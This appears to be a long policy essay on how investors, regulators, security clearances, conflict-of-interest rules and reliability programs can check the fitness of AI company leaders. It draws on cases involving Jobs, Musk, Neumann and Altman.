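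Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, studied 240 sudden deaths of American chief executives between 1950 and 2009. Over the day of the death and the next three trading days, the average abnormal return was −0.31%, because shares rose in 42% of cases and the rises and falls nearly cancelled out. The average size of the movement, up or down, grew from 3.02% in 1950–1969 to 5.22% in 1970–1989 and 7.89% in 1990–2009.

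Investors may therefore have come to think that chief executives matter more. But other research found that individual companies' shares became much more volatile between the 1960s and the 1990s, which would produce larger movements after any event. Quigley and colleagues found that the average movement after the deaths of board chairs who were not chief executives also rose, from 2.44% to 4.38%, but then levelled off at 4.29%. General volatility could explain much of the first increase for chief executives, but it explains the second less well.

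Jenter and colleagues examined 152 sudden deaths between 1980 and 2012. In a tenth of cases, the company's shares fell by at least 13% relative to the market over four days, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. In ordinary four-day periods, the equivalent falls and rises were about 6%. Shares fell by an average of 5.92% after the deaths of young founders and rose by an average of 7.04% after the deaths of old ones.

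Newly listed companies lost 4.0% on average, but the largest third of companies gained slightly, and half the companies in the wider sample had assets below $92 million. These averages are therefore not a sound basis for predicting what would happen to a company worth more than a trillion dollars, such as Anthropic or SpaceX.

### Why a large fall does not show that a leader was fit

A share price reflects a comparison. Quigley explained in Lehigh University's *Sudden CEO Deaths Rock the Stock Market, Now More Than Ever* that investors have to judge both how able the dead executive was and how different the replacement is likely to be. If a company is worth *V* under its present leader and *W* under the expected successor, and changing over costs *c*, then the change in value when the leader goes is

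*W* − *V* − *c*

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion under a healthy chief executive. She starts drinking heavily, and her worsening decisions reduce its value to $90 billion. Under her likely successor it would be worth $80 billion, less $2 billion for the changeover, or $78 billion. If investors knew about the drinking, her departure would lower the company's value by $12 billion. If she had hidden it, they would think the loss was $22 billion. Both figures measure how much the company depended on her, not whether she was fit to approve a model release.

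A rise in share price after a chief executive's death is also ambiguous. *Market reactions to sudden CEO deaths highlight CEOs' importance* (Gilroy, 2016) reports that Tootsie Roll gained 7%, or about $140 million, when its chief executive, Melvin Gordon, died in 2015. His age, 95, could explain the rise, but investors were also speculating that the family might now sell the company.

Share prices contain some information about how well leaders run a business. Jenter and colleagues ranked companies by how their share prices reacted to a chief executive's death. Over the next three years, the failure rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than at similar companies for the third with the worst reactions, and 5.7 points lower for the third with the best. Investors seem to know which chief executives are better for profits than their successors would be. But they are judging relative business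 ability, mostly from outside the company, and a leader can be excellent for profits while taking risks with other people's safety.

Share performance after scandals is also mixed. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) cites an analysis of 12 companies whose chief executives left amid questions about their personal conduct. Over the following year, seven of the stocks did worse than the market and five did better.

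### Steve Jobs's illness

In October 2003 doctors found a rare pancreatic tumour in Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder and chief executive. He put off surgery until July 2004, and Apple told the public only after the operation. The journalist Peter Elkind reported in 2008 that some directors had known for months, and that lawyers had advised them they did not have to disclose it.

By 2008 Steve Jobs had visibly lost weight, and Apple described his health as a private matter. On 5 January 2009 he blamed the weight loss on a hormone imbalance and called the treatment fairly simple, and Apple's shares rose about 4% that day. Nine days later he said his problems were more complex than he had thought and took leave until the end of June. The shares fell about 2% the next day. During his leave he had a liver transplant, which investors learned about from the *Wall Street Journal* in June. The Securities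 and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American disclosure rules, reportedly reviewed what Apple had said but never announced a case.

Investors hardly punished the company for this. Apple's shares rose by about two-thirds between the start of the leave and the end of June, far more than the market. Tim Cook, the chief operating officer, was running the company well, so the share price was a good guide to how Apple was coping but not to Jobs's health. In February 2011, with Jobs on leave again, shareholders rejected a proposal to make Apple adopt and publish a succession planning policy.

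Apple's shares fell less than 1% on the day after Jobs resigned in August 2011, and again on the day after he died that October. Investors had been revising their expectations for years, so these small drops don't show that they thought he was unimportant. Researchers separate sudden deaths from deaths after long illnesses for this reason. Jenter and colleagues also found that small companies often did not announce a chief executive's illness before the death, so Apple's silence was not unusual.

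### The settlement over Elon Musk's posts

On 7 August 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and had "funding secured". The SEC sued him for fraud on 27 September and asked a court to bar him from running any listed company. Tesla's shares fell 14% the next day. On 29 September Musk agreed to a settlement that let him stay as chief executive, and on the next trading day the shares rose 17%. The SEC was acting to protect investors, but many of them plainly feared the penalty it had sought.

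Musk settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and he has maintained that the funding was secured. A jury later cleared him in a lawsuit that investors brought over the posts. Under the settlement, he and Tesla each paid $20 million, he gave up the chairmanship for at least three years, and Tesla added two independent directors. One of them was Larry Ellison, who had recently described himself as a close friend of Musk. Tesla also had to review any post that might contain information important to investors before Musk published it.

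The fine and the change of chair took effect quickly, but the review of Musk's posts worked less well. In February 2019 Musk posted that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year, and corrected himself a few hours later. The SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt, saying that he had not submitted any posts for approval since the review began. His lawyers replied that the post repeated public information and didn't need approval. The judge told the two sides to negotiate, and in April they replaced the general test with a list of topics and required a securities lawyer to check any post about them.

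According to letters that became public in 2021, the SEC then told Tesla that two more posts had broken the rule. In one, from May 2020, Musk called Tesla's share price too high, and the shares fell about 10% that day. Tesla argued that the rule did not cover either post. Musk later asked the courts to free him from the review, but a judge refused in 2022, an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

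The settlement therefore formally remained in force, but it relied on Musk to submit his posts for review and on a company he ran to object to them. The regulator could notice a breach only after a post was published, when the share price had already moved. A similar review of an AI developer's releases would be useless if it began after the developer had published a model's weights.

### Adam Neumann and WeWork

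WeWork rented offices, refitted them and sublet them to other businesses for short periods. In January 2019 its largest investor, the Japanese group SoftBank, valued it at $47 billion. WeWork's co-founder and chief executive, Adam Neumann, controlled a majority of the votes, and no shareholder could remove him.

WeWork was losing money fast and planned to raise at least $3 billion by listing its shares. The listing would also give it access to a bank loan of up to $6 billion. Its prospectus, published on 14 August, showed that Neumann's shares carried 20 votes each, that he owned buildings he leased to WeWork, and that the company had paid a firm he controlled $5.9 million for the right to use the word "We". He returned the payment after criticism. Investors also objected to the losses and the price. In September WeWork reduced his shares to ten votes each, but demand remained weak and the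 company postponed the listing.

Without the listing, WeWork could run out of cash within months. On 24 September Neumann resigned as chief executive and accepted three votes for each of his shares, which ended his voting majority. He said scrutiny of him had become a significant distraction. In October SoftBank agreed to a rescue that valued WeWork at about $8 billion, and Neumann left the board. SoftBank offered him as much as $1.7 billion in share purchases, fees and credit, but he received less after a legal dispute.

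Neumann had to consent at each step, as Musk would have to at SpaceX. He consented because his shares might be worth nothing if the money ran out. But the same investors had financed him for years while he held those votes and leases. His conduct did not suddenly change in September, but the company now needed billions of dollars within weeks and had few other places to find them.

Investors have the most power over a founder just before they hand over money. After that, those who bought ordinary shares can sell them to someone else but can't get their money back from the company.

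### How much money AI developers still need

Anthropic priced its IPO in November 2026. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the range was well below the $2 trillion some had suggested weeks earlier, but AI shares in general were falling. The final price was above the range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Investors paid this price after the founders' guaranteed 50.1% of the vote had been disclosed.

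At that price, the 801 million new shares that Anthropic (2026) had offered would raise about $66.5 billion before fees. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that the company already had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. At that rate, Anthropic could operate for years without needing more money from investors, whereas WeWork had a few months of cash left when Neumann resigned.

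But Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. The cash and the new money together cover about a quarter of that. Revenue could pay for the rest, but if it grows more slowly than expected, Anthropic would have to raise more money from investors or renegotiate with suppliers, and either group could then make demands about who runs the company.

OpenAI now has more reason to listen to investors. It had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. It also plans to list its shares, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) names the law firms working on the listing, so investors may still be able to ask for changes before they buy. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025, as the Miami Herald reported, but it listed in June 2026 with Musk's control intact. Bebchuk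 and Kastiel (2026), in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, had warned that many investors thought so highly of Musk that they might treat his freedom from constraints as an advantage. Investors have even less influence over Google and Meta, which can pay for much of their AI work from advertising.

Investors can attach conditions about how a developer is governed. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it kept the right to reduce the sum to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October. The condition served investors, who wanted ordinary shares in the business, and did not concern Altman's fitness to lead it.

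Some of the largest funders also profit when developers spend more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that companies in the AI chip industry were to supply $26 billion of Anthropic's offering. Microsoft received close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025, according to capefearadvisors. A supplier in that position might be quicker to push out a chief executive who paused training than one who took too many risks. Investors may gain the power to remove a reckless leader when a developer is short of cash, but that is also when delaying a release would cost them most.

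### Key-person terms in AI filings and contracts

American companies must describe the main risks of buying their shares, and many include their dependence on particular executives. In an unusually direct warning, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Question About Elon Musk That SpaceX Refuses to Answer* (2026), SpaceX called Musk the "driving force" behind its growth and said that losing him "whether due to death, disability, or otherwise" could significantly disrupt its management. The company has no key-person life insurance on him. The National Law Review argues that SpaceX's stock market listing in effect spread the risk of his death among the shareholders.

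SpaceX also told investors that Musk divides his time. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) lists his other companies and his former role as an adviser to President Trump among the distractions the filing describes. Someone worried about capture might start with the same list, but SpaceX only has to disclose such problems to investors, not act on them. The disclosure also makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them.

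Anthropic at least recognises, in its warning about Dario Amodei's reputation, that a leader can harm a company by what he says and does while he is still there.

No loan or investment contract of OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX is publicly known to contain a key-person clause. Private contracts may contain them, and even listed companies can black out some terms in the contracts they file. Any such clauses in loans would probably resemble American Apparel's and take effect when the chief executive left. A clause designed to address fitness for duty would instead hold back the next loan instalment while the board investigated a serious concern, and would let the board appoint an interim leader without penalty.

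### Harm that investors do not pay for

Companies write these filings for investors, so the filings concentrate on investors' losses. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) observes that the company described catastrophes and rogue AI agents chiefly as potential costs to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document about risks to everyone else, including who checks its AI systems and whether those people have the authority to overrule them. The same question is worth asking about the people who check its chief executive. Chakravorti runs a register of AI harms that could supply material for such a document, so he has some stake in the idea.

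Liability law could bring shareholders' losses closer to the total damage a developer causes. If courts made a developer pay for the damage its models caused, a careless chief executive would cost shareholders money, giving them a reason to replace him. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If a release by Anthropic did $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most about $1.5 trillion, and other people would bear the remaining 85%. Pension funds that own a little of nearly every company would also suffer much of that wider damage, so they have a reason to care about it, but they can't outvote the founders.

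Compulsory insurance is a partial answer. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents would want to know how a developer decides to release a model, and could charge less if the chief executive couldn't single-handedly overrule a failed safety test. It could also raise the premium every year, long before any disaster. But Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers might also lack the expertise.

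The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would let courts add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay for its recklessness while it still had money. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and a developer might make bad decisions for years without causing an accident that led to a lawsuit.

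Insurance can cover accidents that cause billions of dollars in damage, as it does for American nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, each plant buys $500 million of private cover. After a serious accident, all the operators would also contribute to a shared fund, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. This gives every operator a financial reason to worry about the worst-run plant. Operators are not liable for damage above the total, and Congress decides what to do about it.

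## Security clearances and conflict-of-interest rules

A security clearance is the US government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets. If an AI company wants to do classified work, the government asks its chief executive about foreign friends, personal debts and drug use, subjects that investors and insurers seldom raise. The clearance process is probably the most intrusive routine check that any head of an AI company already faces.

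### How a clearance reaches a chief executive

*A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions* (The Steady State and Cash, 2026) explains that officials make three separate decisions. A facility clearance makes a company eligible for classified work. A personnel clearance makes an individual eligible to see classified information up to a certain level, such as secret or top secret. That person may see a particular document only if officials also decide that the job requires it.

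A government agency or a contractor that already has a facility clearance must sponsor a company for one and explain why the company needs classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, handles most applications and examines whether foreign interests could sway the company. If they could, DCSA may require a proxy agreement, under which American citizens with clearances vote the foreign owner's shares. An AI developer that sells only to consumers and ordinary businesses does not go through this process.

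The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* requires clearances at the same level as the company's own for three roles: the senior management official, who is often the chief executive; the facility security officer, who runs the security programme; and the official responsible for insider threats. The company must also list anyone else with a controlling stake or the authority to influence its management. The government can require these people to obtain clearances or let the board formally exclude them from classified information.

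To exclude someone, the board must affirm that the person holds no position that would enable them to "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" in classified work. A board could truthfully affirm this about a passive investor, but it could hardly do so for a founder who can replace the board.

The senior management official also appoints the security officer and the insider-threat official. A chief executive in that role therefore chooses the people who are supposed to report him. Staff who don't trust those officials can call a government hotline.

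### What clearance holders must disclose

Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (2017) requires clearance holders to report foreign travel and any continuing relationship with a foreign national that involves affection, obligation or intimacy. Holders of top secret clearances must also report foreign business interests, foreign bank accounts and unusual windfalls of $10,000 or more. Everyone with a clearance must report certain behaviour by colleagues, including drug misuse and unexplained wealth, so in principle a junior engineer with a clearance would have to report her chief executive for such behaviour.

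Officials evaluate what they learn using the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, also from 2017. Seven of these are most relevant to fitness for duty.

| Guideline | What raises concern | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Relatives, contacts or investments that expose the person to pressure | Ties too weak to create a conflict of loyalty |
| Personal conduct | Lying on forms, or hiding something a blackmailer could use | Correcting the record promptly, before anyone asks |
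| Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth | Repayment, or a cause beyond the person's control |
| Alcohol consumption | Drinking that impairs judgement | Treatment and a record of change |
| Drug involvement | Illegal use, or misuse of prescribed drugs | Time since last use, abstinence, treatment |
| Psychological conditions | A condition that affects judgement or reliability | Successful treatment; seeking counselling does not count against anyone |
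| Outside activities | Work for a foreign government or business | Ending the work |

The other six cover allegiance, preference for a foreign country, sexual behaviour, crime, the handling of protected information and the misuse of computers. Officials must consider the whole person, but they resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant. This rule makes false alarms common by design, and the government accepts them because turning away a loyal engineer harms it much less than admitting a spy.

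The guidelines cover capture well and impairment fairly well, but they barely address erratic judgement. A chief executive who is sober, solvent and patriotic would probably satisfy them even if his decisions were erratic.

### One case, from report to appeal

Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer with classified contracts holds a top secret clearance. He accepts a large personal loan from a fund owned by a foreign government and tells nobody. A finance employee sees the transfer and informs the security officer, who must pass the report to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA).

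DCSA can send the chief executive written questions, interview him and examine his bank records. The Pentagon can suspend his access in the meantime. If officials can't conclude that his clearance is clearly consistent with the national interest, they send him a statement of reasons. In this case they would probably cite foreign influence, finances and, because he hid the loan, personal conduct.

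He then has 20 days to answer each allegation under oath and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. If he disputes any facts, the government's lawyer must prove them. Once the facts are settled, he must persuade the judge that he should keep the clearance despite them. The losing side has 15 days to appeal to a board that looks for errors in the decision and takes no new evidence. If he loses, he can usually apply again after a year.

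Much of this procedure for contractors' staff stems from the case of another company executive, William Greene, the general manager of a firm that made equipment for the US Navy. In 1953 the government revoked his clearance over alleged Communist associations, and he lost his job without being able to question his accusers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that officials had no authority to treat him this way. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which is still the first legal authority listed for the *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Program* in the Code of Federal Regulations. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Court discouraged judges from second-guessing officials on whether someone deserves a clearance.

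### Losing a clearance and keeping the company

The hypothetical chief executive would lose access to classified reports and meetings, but he could still start a training run, release a model and dismiss the security officer. Greene lost his job because his employer had no use for a manager without a clearance, but a founder with a voting majority has no employer who can dismiss him.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, is a closer comparison. The Atomic Energy Commission took away his clearance in 1954, but he remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton until 1966. More recently, Jensen Huang was running Nvidia without a clearance in early December 2026, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026). Political Wire's *Maybe Jensen Huang Needs a New Lawyer* (2026)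 quotes his testimony that lawyers had advised him not to report a relationship with a Chinese citizen.

The government has more influence over a company that depends on classified work. SpaceX's *S-1/A* warns investors that the company could lose classified contracts without the required clearances. To keep such contracts, a board might replace its chief executive, or name someone else as senior management official and exclude the chief executive from classified information. At an AI developer with little classified revenue, even the threat of losing all of it might not persuade anyone to act.

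### Elon Musk's clearance

The fullest public account of how the system treats a controlling founder concerns Elon Musk. Most of it comes from unnamed sources, and Musk disputes important parts.

In 2018 SpaceX applied to raise Elon Musk's clearance from secret to top secret. That September Musk smoked marijuana, which is illegal under federal law, on Joe Rogan's podcast. The Pentagon reviewed his clearance, and he resubmitted his application form in 2019, according to Mediaite's *WH Reporter Asks John Kirby About Elon Musk*. Approval took more than two years, over twice the average, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk and SpaceX face federal reviews after violations of security* (December 2024). Tesla's factory in China also worried officials.

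The same article described a reporting system that had stopped working properly by 2021. Musk's bodyguards told SpaceX about some of his activities, and a SpaceX team funded by the Air Force passed information to the government. But according to the Times's sources, the reports left out full itineraries, some meetings with foreign leaders, and his use of ketamine, which he has said a doctor prescribed. Staff sometimes asked whether to report things that Musk had already posted publicly, and senior managers told them not to. Some employees complained to the Pentagon's inspector general, and several of them later lost their jobs. One, Cody Miller, emailed executives to accuse them of choosing which rules to follow. Human resources called him the same day and pushed him to resign, and he agreed.

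The New York Times could not establish whether Musk had told anyone to withhold information, and no agency had accused him of revealing secrets. He responded on X that "Deep state traitors" were using the press to attack him.

Musk's clearance also did not cover SpaceX's most sensitive work. About 400 SpaceX employees had access to a category of intelligence that he did not, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Fox Business' *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret*. He could not enter the buildings where they did classified work. The company's lawyers had advised against seeking more access for him, because he might lose the clearance he had if questions arose about drugs and foreign officials. The Times reported that the Air Force had separately denied him access to special access programs, its most tightly held projects. Frank Kendall, then the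 Air Force secretary, said that such a refusal need not imply anything about the person.

The vetting restricted what Musk knew without affecting his power over the company, and it may have left him less informed about some of its most dangerous technology.

| Check | What prompted it | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting for a top secret clearance, from 2018 | SpaceX's application | Granted, reportedly in 2022 |
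| Three years of random drug tests after the podcast | A request from NASA | No trace of drugs or alcohol, according to Musk |
| Air Force decision on special access programs, about 2023 | The programs' own entry rules | Refused, according to unnamed sources |
| Inspector general's review, 2024 | Concerns about SpaceX's reporting | None published |
| Air Force review, November 2024 | Questions from members of Congress | None published |
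| Review by the Pentagon's intelligence and security office, November 2024 | The same questions | None published |

Some of those questions were about reported contacts between Musk and Russian officials, including President Putin. Senator Shaheen's office published a letter asking the inspector general to investigate the contacts. Musk said in 2022 that he had spoken to Putin only once, about space.

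President Trump removed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, and Warren (2025) protested in a letter to the defence secretary. Trump dismissed more than a dozen other inspectors general at the same time, so Storch's removal is not evidence that he wanted to protect Musk. In April, House Oversight Democrats (2025) alleged that the Pentagon's inquiries into Musk's companies had been compromised. In May, they asked for Musk's files under the guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference (House Oversight Democrats, 2025).

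A president can also overrule the clearance system by giving anyone access to secrets or taking it away. In March 2025 Trump ordered his staff to cancel a top secret briefing for Musk on China, according to Axios' *Trump dashed Musk's secret Pentagon briefing on China* (2025). The decision may have been sensible, given Tesla's business in China, but it depended on news of the briefing leaking and on one politician's reaction.

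Outsiders can check little of this. The New York Times sued for a two-page list of Musk's clearances, and a federal judge ordered its release, finding that the public had an interest in whether SpaceX's leader held the right ones (Justice Department, summary in *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Def. Counterintelligence & Sec. Agency*, 2025). Five months later, she let the government withhold one page and redact two entries on the other (Justice Department, *N.Y. Times Co. v. U.S. Defense Counterintelligence & Security Agency*, 2026). Musk had written that he held clearances "that themselves are classified" (Marcus, *Judge forces Trump administration to tell what security clearance Musk had*).

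### What the drug tests can establish

In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had used LSD, cocaine, ecstasy and psychedelic mushrooms, and that executives and directors at his companies were worried. *Tesla, SpaceX leaders concerned over Elon Musk's drug use* (Trudell, 2024) summarizes the report and the responses to it. Musk cited three years of clean random drug tests. His lawyer said that Musk had never failed a test at SpaceX and that the article contained false facts. The Journal also reported that one Tesla director, Linda Johnson Rice, had declined to stand again in 2019 partly because of her concerns about drugs.

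The Times reported in May 2025 that Musk's drug use while advising Trump had gone "well beyond occasional use", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk posts drug test results on X*. Musk wrote "I am NOT taking drugs!" and said he had tried prescription ketamine a few years earlier but had not taken it since. In June he posted a negative test for ketamine, cocaine, ecstasy and other drugs.

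A person who chooses when to take a drug test can wait until it will be negative. Ketamine can almost disappear from the body in about 12 hours, according to the addiction-treatment company cited in Mediaite's *Elon Musk Shares Drug Test Results That Allegedly Show He's Completely Clean*. Three years of random tests are much better evidence, provided they are random and cover the right substances. The standard federal workplace panel does not include ketamine, LSD or psychedelic mushrooms, and nobody has published the panel that SpaceX used. In the report that Musk called lies, the Times also cited people who said he was warned in advance of SpaceX's tests. An outside laboratory that chose the dates and sent the results straight to NASA would have removed most of these doubts, and its results would have supported Musk if he was telling the truth.

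### Recusal and Altman's outside holdings

A chief executive can also serve an outside interest when the interest is his own. Suppose he owns a fraction *g* of an AI developer and a fraction *h* of one of its suppliers. Each dollar that the developer overpays the supplier changes his wealth by

*h* − *g*

If a leader owns 2% of the developer and 20% of its supplier, he gains $180 million when the developer overpays the supplier by $1 billion. Giving a leader no shares in the developer, as OpenAI did with Sam Altman, removes one temptation but slightly increases the incentive to overpay, because he bears none of the developer's loss.

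Companies normally handle a conflict of interest by recusal, meaning that the person with the conflict stays out of the decision. Delaware law protects a deal involving such a conflict from most legal challenges if well-informed directors with no stake in the deal approve it. Listed American companies must also disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. That rule did not apply to OpenAI in late 2026 because its shares were not yet listed.

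Altman invested $375 million in the fusion company Helion in 2021 and chaired its board. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that OpenAI was discussing buying large amounts of electricity from Helion and that Altman had recused himself from the talks. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, said Altman had followed the company's policies and been open about his investments. OpenAI also made a deal that year with Reddit, in which Altman held a large stake. The companies announced that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the negotiations and that OpenAI's independent directors had approved the terms.

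These arrangements look adequate for a single contract, but they can't remove a more general conflict. A chief executive who decides to build more data centres raises the demand for electricity, and therefore the likely value of his energy investments, whichever company wins the contract. He can't recuse himself from deciding how fast his company should grow and still be its chief executive. This doesn't mean Helion influenced Altman's plans, since he had plenty of other reasons to want more computing power.

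Recusal also works only if someone else knows about the holding. Helen Toner said in 2024 that Altman had not told OpenAI's board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young AI companies. OpenAI replied that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. It transferred control of the fund to someone else that year. A board could learn of such holdings more reliably from an annual list checked by an outside accountant than from the leader's memory.

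Conflict-of-interest rules may be hard to enforce against a powerful leader, even when the conflict is known. Tesla bought the solar company SolarCity in 2016, when Musk was chairman and the largest shareholder of both. He recused himself from some board votes but kept discussing the deal with Tesla's managers and bankers. A Delaware judge found in 2022 that he had been too involved in the deal, but ruled for him because the price was fair.

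Federal employees face stricter rules. It is a crime for them to take part in a government matter that affects their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. Whether this rule covers an executive who advises the government depends on his formal status. Demarest (2026) reported in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study* that Musk began advising the administration again in September 2026, on a study of automated and AI-powered weapons. McQue and Bowman (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries* that the study's recommendations could benefit SpaceX and Anduril, the arms company founded by another adviser, Palmer Luckey.

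### When the home government is the outside interest

Clearance rules look for loyalty to foreign governments. They offer no protection when the government doing the vetting is the one applying pressure.

China has reportedly gone as far as restricting travel by some AI founders and employees. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that they might reveal secrets, or that American authorities might detain an executive and use him as a bargaining chip. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta.

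Travel limits may well make it harder for a foreign government to recruit or threaten these people, but they also leave a founder with fewer ways to refuse his own government. A founder who can't leave the country, and whose company needs official approval for its investors, would find it risky to turn down a request for early access to a model. Outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has faced such a request, and no public rule would require him to disclose it.

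American officials have used other kinds of pressure. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that suppliers should not restrict lawful military uses. Anthropic kept its leader and was able to challenge the measures in court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked them, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation.

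### Proposals to vet the leaders of AI developers

Most proposals for vetting at AI companies aim to prevent theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in *Situational Awareness* (2024) for extreme vetting and security clearances at the leading laboratories, mainly to keep their secrets from China. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommended insider-threat programmes and giving fewer people access to the weights. A chief executive with access would fall under such rules. But the natural remedy if he failed the vetting would be to revoke his access, and he could still order someone else to release the model.

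A law aimed at decisive control would have to tie vetting to specific decisions. It could bar a developer from training or releasing a frontier model on the sole authority of anyone who had not passed. For founders who hold a majority of the votes, Congress could adapt the proxy agreement so that independent trustees voted the shares of a controller who failed. This would supply the power to act that is missing at SpaceX, but it would also be a drastic interference with someone's property because of a finding about his character.

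Existing clearances would be a poor template in some respects. They generally require American citizenship, which would exclude Demis Hassabis, the British head of Google DeepMind, along with many of the field's best researchers. They rely heavily on self-reporting, and the polygraphs some agencies add are too inaccurate to make up for that. The people who file reports on a clearance holder often work for that person, as they did at SpaceX.

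The more serious objection is that a government could use vetting to punish dissent. The charges against Oppenheimer included his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. In 2022 the US energy secretary voided the decision against him, citing a flawed process. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was rigged. The order accused Krebs of abusing his office. It also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where he was an executive. Fewer than ten people there held clearances, and they were unimportant to the company's business, but the order still led Krebs to resign within about a week. He said that the government was punishing dissent.

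A government could use vetting to influence AI executives even if it never failed anyone. A chief executive whose licence to approve releases was due for renewal next spring might hesitate to refuse a Pentagon request this autumn. Vetting meant to detect capture would then have led to capture by the government itself. The officials would also hold his bank records and medical history.

Clearance holders normally get written reasons, a hearing and an appeal, and a federal law prohibits officials from using clearances to retaliate against whistleblowers. But Trump bypassed the ordinary procedure in Krebs's case, and after *Egan* a court may be reluctant to examine the reasons. A vetting law for AI leaders could assign the decision to a panel whose members the president could not easily dismiss, rather than to agencies that buy or use the models. The law could limit the panel to specified facts,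 such as an undisclosed foreign loan or a failed drug test, and forbid it to consider opinions or refusals to sell. Judges could review the evidence in full, because most of it would not be secret.

If the only penalty for a doubtful finding were that a second person chosen by the board had to approve releases for 90 days, an honest mistake would do limited harm and a vindictive official would gain little. Forced removal would need much stronger evidence. Even the milder penalty would reassure few people in a country whose president could ignore the panel, and it would do nothing about a leader whose only fault was terrible judgement.

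## Personnel reliability programs, and the leaders they leave out

A person can hold a valid security clearance and still be too exhausted, drunk or distressed to work safely. The US armed forces therefore also run a personnel reliability program for people who work with nuclear weapons. They certify these people for dangerous duties, monitor them continuously and suspend them when their reliability is in doubt. The program covers pilots, guards and crane operators, but not the president, who can order a nuclear attack.

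### How the military certifies people for nuclear duty

The Pentagon set up its Personnel Reliability Program in the early 1960s. The current rules appear in the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024). Commanders first list the posts that give someone access to a nuclear weapon, its launch codes or its materials, and keep the list as short as the mission allows. Posts that also involve technical knowledge, such as those of missile crews and repair technicians, are "critical", and the rest, such as that of a crane operator who moves the weapons, are "controlled". Staff without such access, such as a cook on the same base, need no certification.

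Candidates need a recent security investigation and a drug test. People in certain command-and-control posts also face random polygraph tests, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). A medical officer reads each candidate's health records and advises the certifying official, usually the unit's commander, on which medical facts matter. The official then reads the candidate's personnel file, interviews them and decides. The official must look for emotional stability, integrity and sound judgement as well as technical skill, so the program is at least meant to cover erratic judgement, which security clearances barely address.

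Once certified, people must report their own problems and any worrying behaviour by certified colleagues. Anyone who keeps quiet may have their own reliability questioned. For example, an officer quoted in Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its Personnel Reliability Program* said people in these posts have to tell their commander about a pending divorce.

Suppose a missile officer's marriage is ending and a doctor prescribes her a sedative. The clinic must tell her commander immediately if the drug could affect her ability to make critical decisions. He can suspend her from nuclear duty without proving she did anything wrong. The suspension lasts up to three months, and he can extend it to a year in three-month steps. He can return her to duty as soon as the problem has passed.

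If the problem remains after a year, the commander must decertify her. He gives her written reasons, and a more senior reviewing official decides whether to approve the removal. To return, she must get permission from her service's headquarters and be screened again. Someone decertified for alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare, and get a favourable prognosis.

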